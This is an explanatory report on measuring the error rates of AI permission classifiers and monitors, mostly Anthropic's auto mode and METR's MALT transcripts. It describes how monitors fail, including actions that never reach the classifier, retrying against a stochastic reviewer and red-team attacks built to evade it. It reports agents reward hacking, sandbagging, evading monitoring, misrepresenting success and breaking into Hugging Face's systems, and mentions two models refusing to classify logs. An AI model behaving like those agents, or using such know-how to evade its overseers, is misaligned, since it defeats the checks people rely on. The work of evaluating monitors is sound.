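Software doesn't get bored, and Anthropic found that auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands however long a session had lasted. But a classifier's error rates still depend on which actions are sent to it, what information it receives about them, and which version is running.

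The error rates quoted earlier for auto mode's two stages come from Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation, which used three sets of cases. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published rates and the number of cases.

| Test set | Cases | Fast filter alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms | 0.3% to 0.5% |
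| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 6.6% misses | 17% misses | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses | 4% to 7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic's own staff, who may use the agent differently from its customers. The 52 real overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The synthetic set is much larger because Anthropic could generate as many cases as it wanted. It also disguised many of them. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is the least precise of the three because it is based on only 52 cases.

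Nine misses in 52 cases make 17.3%. To find the range of true miss rates that are compatible with such a result, let n be the number of dangerous cases and p the share that the reviewer missed. The two ends of the 95% interval are then approximately

(p + 2/n ± 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1/n²)) ÷ (1 + 4/n).

For 9 misses in 52 cases, this gives (0.212 ± 0.112) ÷ 1.077, or 9% to 30%. With ten times as many cases and the same share of misses, the range would be 14% to 21%. Zero misses in 52 cases would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 7%.

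The formula assumes that the cases are independent. It gives an interval of 28% to 65% for the 11 misses in 24 in the web-browsing study, but each participant judged two wrong answers with each interface, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. An interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the 52 actions were easier or harder to judge than dangerous actions in general, the 17% would be off by an amount that no formula can calculate.

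### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a miss rate of 81%. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named a target, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

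In one case, the user asks the agent to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster also holds jobs with very similar names that the agent has no permission to touch. A fixed rule determined which targets were allowed, based on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system. An AI model then judged each action against that rule, and a human annotator agreed with the model on 44 of 50 randomly chosen actions.

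The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected targets outside the allowed set. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). Ji and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling whole requests instead of single actions, because actions from the same request tend to resemble each other.

Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project folder. Auto mode allows the agent to make such edits without a check, on the grounds that users can review them through version control. In the test environment, files in that folder recorded which jobs, services and stored objects existed, and the agent often edited them directly when it could not find the usual command.

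A user who wants to know how many unauthorised changes get through should count the 51, while an engineer who wants to improve the classifier should leave them out. Their number depends on how the researchers built the environment. In many real systems, deleting a line from a local list would not delete the stored file it refers to.

The classifier did badly even on the 160 actions it judged. It missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%). It therefore blocked about the same share of both groups, which is no better than blocking at random. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on and 38 with all permission checks off.

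Part of the explanation is probably that the classifier couldn't see the output of the agent's commands. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the commands themselves, but withholds the output so that hostile text there can't influence the verdict. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and picks one, the classifier can't see the list to check who owns that job. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback, and many of the cases in the ambiguous test depend on such details.

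In the parts of the system where mistakes could do more damage, auto mode's catch rate rose from 12% to 25%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%. The classifier seems to have used a lower threshold there without getting any better at telling actions it should flag from those it shouldn't.

A miss rate depends on both the reviewer and the test set, so the 81% does not show that the 17% was wrong, and Ji and colleagues say the two are not comparable. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in ordinary work, whereas the ambiguous test deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Within the ambiguous test, auto mode missed 53% of unauthorised actions when the task was to cancel jobs and 93% when it was to delete stored files. The overall figure is closer to the higher one because 84 of the 142 unauthorised actions came from the file-deletion tasks. A team that mostly cancels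 jobs would get a better estimate from the 53%, and a still better one from cases drawn from its own work.

### Attacks designed to get past the reviewer

Some evaluators deliberately look for a reviewer's weak points, a practice called red-teaming. Apollo Research red-teamed auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, auto mode's classifier at first missed 12% of the attacks. After Apollo Research shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The miss rate then fell to 7%.

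Both percentages cover the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it never had access to. Only the unseen set is a fair test of the changes, because engineers can fix the failures they know about without making the classifier better in general. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of this set, the new one would miss about 8%.

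Anthropic does not give the number of attacks, so nobody can calculate an interval for these rates. It also does not report whether the stronger classifier stops more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods and the lessons but gives no miss rates, so the classifier's maker is the only source for them.

### Running the same case more than once

A language model may block an action on one run and allow the same action on the next, so an evaluator should run every case several times. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. In prompt injection, a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to divert the agent from its task. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on.

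Ten runs of one scenario give less information than one run each of ten different scenarios. If all 720 attempts were independent, the formula above would give an upper limit of about 0.6% for the success rate. If the ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the test would contain only 72 independent cases, and the limit would be about 5%. The real uncertainty is somewhere between the two.

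The perfect score is also very weak evidence of auto mode's ability as a reviewer. With all permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time, or about 2 in 2,160. The models resisted nearly every attack, so auto mode had almost nothing to catch. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on its model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer on. If the two modes differ in nothing else, the reviewer stopped about 7 in 10 of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

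Two reviewers with the same average miss rate can let through different numbers of dangerous actions when the agent can retry. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous actions on average. One always misses the same 20 of 100, while the other has a 20% chance of missing each of the 100 on each run. If the agent tries every action up to three times, the first reviewer still lets 20 through, but the second lets through about 49, because its chance of stopping an action three times in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Auto mode lets the agent try again after a block and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row. An evaluator should therefore report how often the reviewer caught each case as well as the overall average.

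Anthropic's own figures may include repeated runs. No whole number of misses in 52 cases gives a miss rate of 6.6%, since 3 misses give 5.8% and 4 give 7.7%. Averaging several runs could give 6.6%, but Anthropic does not say how it calculated the figure.

### When the reviewer changes

An automated reviewer's measured error rates may stop applying as soon as its maker updates it. The classifier Anthropic evaluated in March ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August, Anthropic had added information about whether a code repository is public and about unsaved work that a command might destroy, so neither the 17% nor the 81% describes the later version. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when new versions of a monitor appear.

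The same product name sometimes refers to different reviewers. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems, including a version of auto mode that uses Anthropic's rules and instructions but a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to apply them. Results for that version can't be carried over to the classifier that Anthropic's customers use.

A new version can also improve on one kind of case without improving on another. Transpara is a commercial program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran an old and a new version of it on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. Radiologists had found 737 cancers at screening. Doctors diagnosed another 200, called interval cancers, after screening had not found them, usually within two years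 of a normal result. Some of these may not have been visible on the mammogram.

| Group | Cases | Top score, old version | Top score, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 737 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 200 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 3,071 | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 117,709 | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version gave its top score to 47 more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but to one fewer of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. It also gave the top score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily. The program may now agree more with radiologists, both where they are right and where they are wrong. A hospital that wants it to find what its radiologists overlook would have gained nothing on the interval cancers. The combined result for all 937 cancers would hide this, because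 the share with a top score rose from 78% to 83%.

The totals also don't show how many individual verdicts changed. Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. The rate moved by only half a percentage point, although almost a quarter of these women would have had a different result. To see such changes, an evaluator has to keep the old version's verdict on every case and compare it with the new version's.

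## Comparing a human and an automated reviewer on the same cases

Error rates depend on the cases, so if an evaluator tests people on one set of commands and a program on another, nobody can tell how much of the difference in error rates comes from the commands. In a paired design, both judge every case, and neither sees the other's verdict.

The evaluator also has to decide what information each reviewer gets. Both should see the same evidence if the aim is to find out which judges it better. If the aim is to decide which to put in charge, each should have whatever it would have at work. An engineer may remember that a server went out of use last week, and a program can read a whole session's history in seconds. The choice can change the result. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (2026) compares language models with people at judging how far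 a study's design might have distorted its findings. The models were less accurate and often missed context that specialists take for granted. Supplying that context would make the test fairer to the models but a worse guide to how they would do without it.

### The same 1,053 commands, judged twice

Anthropic's study of paid testers has a paired design, because the classifier judged the same dangerous commands that the testers saw in their permission prompts. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

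| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 137 commands that both blocked and the 110 that both let through can't show which reviewer is better. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, therefore uses only the 806 commands on which they disagreed. If testers and classifier had the same catch rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and about 403 would favour each side. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

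(800 − 6)² ÷ 806 = 782.

If the catch rates were equal, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 782. When there are few disagreements, an evaluator should instead treat each one as a fair coin toss and calculate the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

The test shows that there is a difference but not how large it is. With b and c for the two kinds of disagreement and n for the number of cases, the difference in catch rates is (b − c) ÷ n, and its standard error is

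√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

Here the difference is 794 ÷ 1,053, or 75 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 73 to 78 points.

Pairing matters more when the reviewers are closely matched. Suppose a person catches 160 of 200 dangerous cases and a program catches 170. Those totals can arise in very different ways:

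| | Both catch | Only the person | Only the program | Neither | Program's lead, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few disagreements | 155 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 1 to 9 points |
| Many disagreements | 135 | 25 | 35 | 5 | −3 to 13 points |

The program is probably better if it and the human disagreed on only a few cases, but if they disagreed on many, its 5-point lead could easily be luck. Readers can't tell which happened from a report that gives only the totals, 80% and 85%.

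When cases come in groups, the evaluator has to keep the groups together. Zubeldia and colleagues did this in their test of AI peer reviewers by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random and comparing two systems on each draw. On astrophysics papers, the intervals for the two best systems overlapped, at about 64% to 77% and 55% to 68%, but the difference was significant in the direct comparison. The common shortcut of checking whether two separate intervals overlap misses differences like this one.

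Grouping may also affect the August study, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only 20, about 50 testers would have seen each one, and the classifier's 1,053 verdicts might carry little more information than 20 would. Its 11% miss rate could then mean that it consistently missed 2 of the 20 commands, and the true rate could be between 3% and 31%. Even at 31%, the classifier's miss rate would be much lower than the testers'.

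### What the testers' result measures

The gap is therefore real for these people and these commands, but there are several reasons why it might be smaller elsewhere.

The commands were clearly dangerous, so most testers who read one properly would presumably have recognised the danger. The 13.6% therefore probably depends more on how many testers read the commands than on how well they judged them. In ambiguous cases, users have an advantage that the study removed, because they know what they meant. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the classifier has to guess whether that includes the copies on the server. Auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised changes in the test of ambiguous requests, but that test had no human reviewers, so nobody knows whether humans would have done better or worse, or by how much.

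The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Growing inattention may explain the fall, but so may differences between testers, because each met only one dangerous command and the early and late figures therefore come from different people. For example, someone who clicks without reading may get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. Either way, long sessions account for only a small part of the gap, because testers missed 83% of the commands even early on.

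An engineer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a prompt than these testers did and is better informed to judge it, but she may also be in more of a hurry. The study can't show which effect is larger.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't list the commands or say who chose them. The classifier's rules target actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the person who chose the commands had those rules in mind, the classifier had an advantage.

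Testers answered many ordinary prompts before and after the dangerous one, so the share they refused would be an easy and fair estimate of the missing human false-alarm rate. A second table of the testers' and the classifier's decisions on those harmless commands would allow the same paired comparison for false alarms.

In an October 2026 update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several paid plans. The figures cover only Claude Code, the coding agent. Users of the other apps may be less able to recognise a dangerous command, and the classifier will review different actions, so both error rates need to be measured again.

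### Approval rates

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them do so by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't calculate users' error rates from the approval rate alone. Suppose a user approves 97% of 1,000 prompts, 10 of which are dangerous. If the 30 refusals include all 10 dangerous commands, the miss rate is 0% and the false-alarm rate is 2%. If they include none, the miss rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is 3%.

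The figure includes any harmless prompts that users refused, so if nearly all prompts are harmless, users' false-alarm rate in ordinary use is at most about 3%.

Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. This rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste.

The same caution applies to a program's refusals. Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful there. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so the blocks at Gusto could all be false alarms.

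In practice, manual review also covers fewer commands than the study suggests, because some commands run without prompting the user. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Without the classifier, people who work this way would often have no reviewer at all.

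### Comparing sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval and auto mode in real work, which avoids the artificial setting but means the two reviewers did not judge the same cases. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, using two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

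Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 63 in both modes. If it flags a total of 1,000 sessions in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no harm. If it instead flags more harmless sessions in manual mode, the percentages could understate a real benefit of auto mode. Anthropic could settle this by reporting how many sessions there were in each mode and how many the pipeline flagged.

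The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the people using it had chosen it, perhaps for safer work. But auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, which gives each session more opportunities for harm and would make the mode look worse. Anthropic used only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis, and those users may not be typical of either group.

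The grading model may also miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier. It would then miss a larger share of the harms in the auto-mode sessions than in the other sessions, which would exaggerate auto mode's advantage. People could check for this by grading a random sample from each group without knowing which group each session came from.

The comparison supports the tester study, since two weak designs with different faults found a difference in the same direction. But the ratio of 6.3 to 2.4 is not a usable estimate of how much harm auto mode prevents. To get one, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random and count harm in all sessions.

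### Planted errors in medical papers

A study of medical peer review found a similarly wide gap. In an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models clinical trial reports with planted flaws, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, while human reviewers had found 27%.

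The human figure comes from a 2008 study of 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the researchers took three published trial reports, removed the authors' names and added errors so that each had nine major and five minor ones. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each report. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, puts the average at 2.58 to 3.0 major errors found per report, or 29% to 33%, slightly above the preprint's 27%.

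The people and the models reviewed the same papers but had different tasks, because nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reasonably recommend rejection and stop, whereas a model keeps going. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair for this reason (*Science*, quoted in Geekweek).

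The objection is sound, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The reviewers found nearly three major errors on average, so they can't all have stopped at the first. They don't seem to have rushed, either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports average review times of just under two hours in a trial of training for *BMJ* reviewers, apparently the one behind the 2008 study. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes. Nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one major error or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Some of these reviewers may have stopped early, but others must have missed nearly everything.

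Counting errors is also the wrong measure if the reviewer's job is to keep bad papers out of a journal. The relevant result is then the reviewer's verdict on the whole paper. A reviewer who reports one of nine major errors (11%) and recommends rejection does that job better than one who reports eight (89%) but recommends minor corrections.

Instructions also affect how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 computer science papers and gave the papers to two older models. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when given a one-sentence instruction to verify the content. If one sentence can nearly double the share of errors a model finds, a comparison between models told to look for errors and people asked for an ordinary review will partly measure the difference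 in instructions.

Scoring can also favour the model. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a newsletter essay by allenlimd, criticises another study, in which an AI scored 89% on decisions about patient care and doctors scored 34%. The scoring scheme gave points for 22 items and took none away for unnecessary tests, so an answer that listed everything would earn most of the points. Counting how many planted errors a reviewer finds has the same weakness unless someone also counts the false complaints. In Rust's experiment, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the unaltered control cases. Some of those flaws may be real, since published trials have faults too, but without a matching human figure we can't compare false-alarm rates.

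To check whether the models had memorised the old papers, Rust's team planted the same 14 types of error in 58 trials published in 2026, mostly after the models' training had ended. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for its score, but the human figure still comes from the 2008 papers. Gomenyuk (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports for the Russian science site N+1 that the judges were two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, working from a fixed answer key. The key leaves less room for favouritism, though judges from another company would have been a better choice.

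The models' lead also depends on the papers and on which model is used. The weakest of the 15 models found 53%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Litvak tested no human reviewers and did not measure false positives.

Stronger incentives might help human reviewers narrow the gap. Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University took 134 reviews by well-paid academics and had a Claude model review the same papers. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87% of the time, while an AI judge preferred it in every pair, as Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports. This paired comparison sets a demanding human standard, but it measures which review the judges preferred, and a persuasive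 review can still miss an error.

A fairer version of the medical test would recruit present-day human reviewers and ask both them and the automated reviewer to list every serious methodological error, up to a fixed number. The same judges would then score all the reports without knowing who wrote them, counting false complaints as well as real errors found.

### A person's point and a program's curve

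On the ROC graph, a person who answers yes or no appears as a single point, while a program with an adjustable threshold appears as a curve. One compares them by reading the program's catch rate off the curve at the person's false-alarm rate. If the curve passes above the person's point, the program can catch more dangerous cases with no more false alarms.

In practice, the program will run at one threshold, and somebody has to choose it before the test, using other cases. Picking the best threshold after seeing the results fits the program to the test set and gives it an advantage over the human reviewers, who can't adjust their decisions afterward.

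Averaging several people's results can also make them look worse than they are. The strict and lenient radiologists from the earlier example lie on practically the same curve. One has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and the other has 95% and 50%, so their averages are 87.5% and 35%. Because the curve bends, this midpoint lies below it. At a false-alarm rate of 35%, the catch rate on the curve is about 90%, so a program exactly as good as either radiologist would appear 2 to 3 points better than the pair. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the program with each person separately and then averaging the differences.

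The August study gives no false-alarm rate for the human testers, but we can calculate how low it would have to be for them to match the classifier. The classifier's 89% catch rate and its 0.4% false-alarm rate from the March evaluation give a distance of about 3.9 on the bell-curve model. The testers caught 13.6%, so to reach the same distance they would have to wrongly refuse only about 3 harmless commands in 10 million. On this model, the testers' greater readiness to approve can't account for the gap.

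But the model assumes that the reviewer looks at each case. A tester who reads one prompt in seven with perfect judgement and approves the rest unread would catch about 14% of dangerous commands and raise no false alarms. The tester would get an extremely high ability score from the formula, even though the classifier would stop far more dangerous commands. Inattention is a separate problem from poor discrimination or a high threshold, and it needs a different remedy, such as fewer prompts.

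### How much worse is acceptable

An organisation may be willing to use a program that is slightly worse than its staff if it is much cheaper or faster. Before the test, the evaluator sets the largest shortfall that would be tolerable, called the non-inferiority margin. The evaluator accepts the program only if even the worst value in the 95% interval for the difference is within that margin. Trials of AI in mammography screening have used such margins.

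Suppose a person and a program judge the same 500 dangerous cases. Both catch 370, only the person catches 30, only the program catches 25, and neither catches 75. The person's catch rate is 80% and the program's is 79%. By the formula above, the program's true rate could be from 4 points lower to 2 points higher than the person's. The program would therefore pass if the margin were 5 points, but not if it were 3.

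Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence than finding one. If, out of 50 cases, the person catches 3 that the program misses and the program catches 2 that the person misses, McNemar's test shows no significant difference. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the difference in catch rates runs from the program being 11 percentage points worse to 7 points better. A small enough study will fail to find a significant difference between almost any two reviewers, so a company that wants to call its product "as good as a human" has a reason to test it on few cases.

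The margin has to fit the human miss rate. A margin of 5 points lets a program miss a quarter more dangerous cases than people do if people miss 20% of them, but three and a half times as many if people miss 2%. False alarms need a separate margin, because otherwise a program could pass by blocking nearly everything.

When there is no trusted reference verdict, an automated reviewer's disagreement with a person can be compared with the disagreement between two people. *A new peer reviewer?* (2026) makes this comparison for ratings of the risk of bias in orthopaedic trials. Two human raters reached opposite yes-or-no decisions in 2.4% of cases, whereas two AI models reversed the human decision in 7.7% and 8.9%. By that standard, the models were not interchangeable with a second person. But the comparison measures only agreement, so it would also count against a model that was right where the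 human was wrong.

Margins can add up over successive versions. If each new classifier's catch rate only has to come within 5 points of the previous one's, four updates could lower the catch rate by up to 20 points without any of them failing the test. Evaluators should therefore test every version against the original human standard.

### Average and careful reviewers

All of these methods need a human standard, and Anthropic chose the average reviewer. It set out to test whether auto mode is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". The software developer Simon Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that auto mode's risks from attacks such as prompt injection and data theft are far lower than those of "the average human reviewer".

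The average is a sensible standard for a default setting. A company that chooses one arrangement for many users wants to reduce the total harm, which depends on how those users behave, including the ones who never read a prompt.

An individual user needs to compare auto mode with their own catch rate, which may differ from the average. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that every tester had about a one-in-seven chance of stopping the command, or that one tester in seven always reads prompts and the others never do. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is closer to the truth, auto mode is much safer for six people out of seven and possibly less safe for the seventh.

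All 1,053 commands were clearly dangerous, but the classifier allowed 116 of them, a miss rate of 11% with an interval of about 9% to 13%. An engineer who reads every command before running it might stop 98% of such commands. The classifier would then be about 9 points worse than the engineer and would fail any reasonable non-inferiority test. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is consistent with this comparison.

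The 98% is a guess, however, and careful reviewers need to be measured too. In the 2008 peer-review study, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in one report, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A reviewer two standard deviations above that average would have found about 6 of the 9 major errors, or roughly 70%. That is far better than 27% but still well below the best model's 96%. Most of the programmers who missed a defect when checking an agent's code had looked for problems.

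Careful review also takes time, so it can't be the standard for every case. An engineer can spend ten minutes on a database deletion that comes up twice a month, but not on each of dozens of routine prompts a day. For those prompts, a fair comparison would measure the automated reviewer against her catch rate on the fiftieth prompt of the day.

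## From error rates to numbers of misses and false alarms

An organisation that uses a reviewer needs to know how many dangerous cases the reviewer will miss in a month and how many false alarms someone will have to sort out. Both numbers depend on the base rate of dangerous cases as well as on the reviewer's error rates.

Take a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions and stops 0.4% of harmless ones, as auto mode's two stages did in Anthropic's March evaluation. Suppose it judges 100,000 actions at three assumed base rates:

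| Base rate | Dangerous | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in every row. The number of catches falls in proportion to the number of dangerous actions. An engineer who investigates the flagged actions would find that two out of three are dangerous at the highest base rate, but only one out of 49 at the lowest, although the reviewer's error rates are the same in every row.

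Odds make this calculation quicker. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds that an action is dangerous are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.83 ÷ 0.004, or about 208. The new odds are 208 to 999, a probability of 17%. A pass multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by the share of harmless actions that pass, here 0.17 ÷ 0.996, so about 1 in 5,900 passed actions is dangerous. If the reviewer moves to other work with equally hard cases, the two multipliers still apply and only the base rate needs changing.

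The base rate has to count the same unit as the error rates. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found a severe case of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions and a severe case of misrepresenting success in around 2%. But a session contains many actions. If every session had 50 actions, and each bad session had one bad action, the base rate would be 1 in 2,500 actions. With the multiplier of 208, a base rate of 2% gives a precision of 81%, while 1 in 2,500 gives 8%. Applying the session figure to a reviewer of single actions would therefore overstate its precision about tenfold.

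### Precision on a test set

Evaluators fill their test sets with dangerous cases because a miss rate based on only a handful would be unreliable. This inflates precision. If half of the 100,000 actions were dangerous, the same reviewer would catch 41,500 and raise 200 false alarms, for a precision of 99.5%. A vendor could truthfully report that figure, but a customer whose base rate is 1 in 1,000 would find that five flags in six are wrong.

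MALT, a dataset from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much the mix of harmful and harmless cases matters. It contains 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, an agent cheated on its task unprompted, which researchers call reward hacking. In another 1,505, METR had instructed a model to sabotage the task or hold back its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. People read 1,014 of the remaining transcripts and confirmed that the runs were harmless. METR then had language models score how suspicious the transcripts looked. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the best of these models caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

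On those numbers, a monitor for reward hacking would catch about 90 runs and raise 51 false alarms, for a precision of 64%. A monitor for sandbagging would catch about 1,174 runs and also raise 51 false alarms, for a precision of 96%. The sandbagging monitor catches a smaller share of the runs it looks for, but its precision is higher because MALT contains many more of them. METR could produce sandbagging on demand but had to search for natural reward hacking. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the reward-hacking monitor's precision would be 1.7%. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT are not a meaningful base rate, partly because its staff found cases by looking for odd scores and keywords such as "cheating".

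The false-alarm rate may also differ in real use. In its main test, METR had monitors separate one kind of misbehaviour from entirely harmless runs, and left out runs with other kinds of odd behaviour. Real use includes such runs, and a monitor will flag some of them. Wrong labels can also distort the rate. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless without checking are mislabelled. If all of those were reward hacking, a monitor that flags 5% of harmless runs and 87% of bad ones would flag about 10% of the set, so its false-alarm rate would look twice as high as it is. METR avoided this by scoring monitors only on runs that people had read.

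Anyone already running a monitor can skip the conversion and measure precision directly by reading a random sample of the cases it flags. This takes much less work than measuring the miss rate, which also requires reading cases it passed.

### AI auditors reading agents' transcripts

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For its investigation, METR relied on AI models to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Hall and Thompson (2026) ran a pilot, described in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, to find out how far people can trust AI auditors.

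Hall and Thompson reran METR's test on the MALT transcripts with two of the original models (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Two more Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they stayed close to METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

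At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news item on the pilot, reports 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and a range of 71% to 81% for sandbagging. In METR's own test, GPT-5 was the best monitor and caught 87% of the reward hacking. That figure is based on 103 cases, which gives an interval of about 79% to 93%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. METR publicly released only about two thirds of its transcripts, and the two tests may have used different transcripts.

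The sandbagging figures are weaker evidence. METR produced those cases by instructing the agent to sandbag, then had another model edit the instructions out of the agent's reasoning. METR says the prompted cases are often obvious and expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to detect from a single transcript.

OpenTools reports that, at scale, there would be 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. This ratio depends on the base rate, the share of transcripts that are bad. For an auditor that catches 98% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, it corresponds to about 1 bad transcript in 30. If 1 in 1,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise 51 false alarms for every real catch, and a team that had planned for the original ratio would have far too few people to read the flagged transcripts.

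Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. An analyst can correct a total for misses and false alarms without knowing which verdicts are wrong:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

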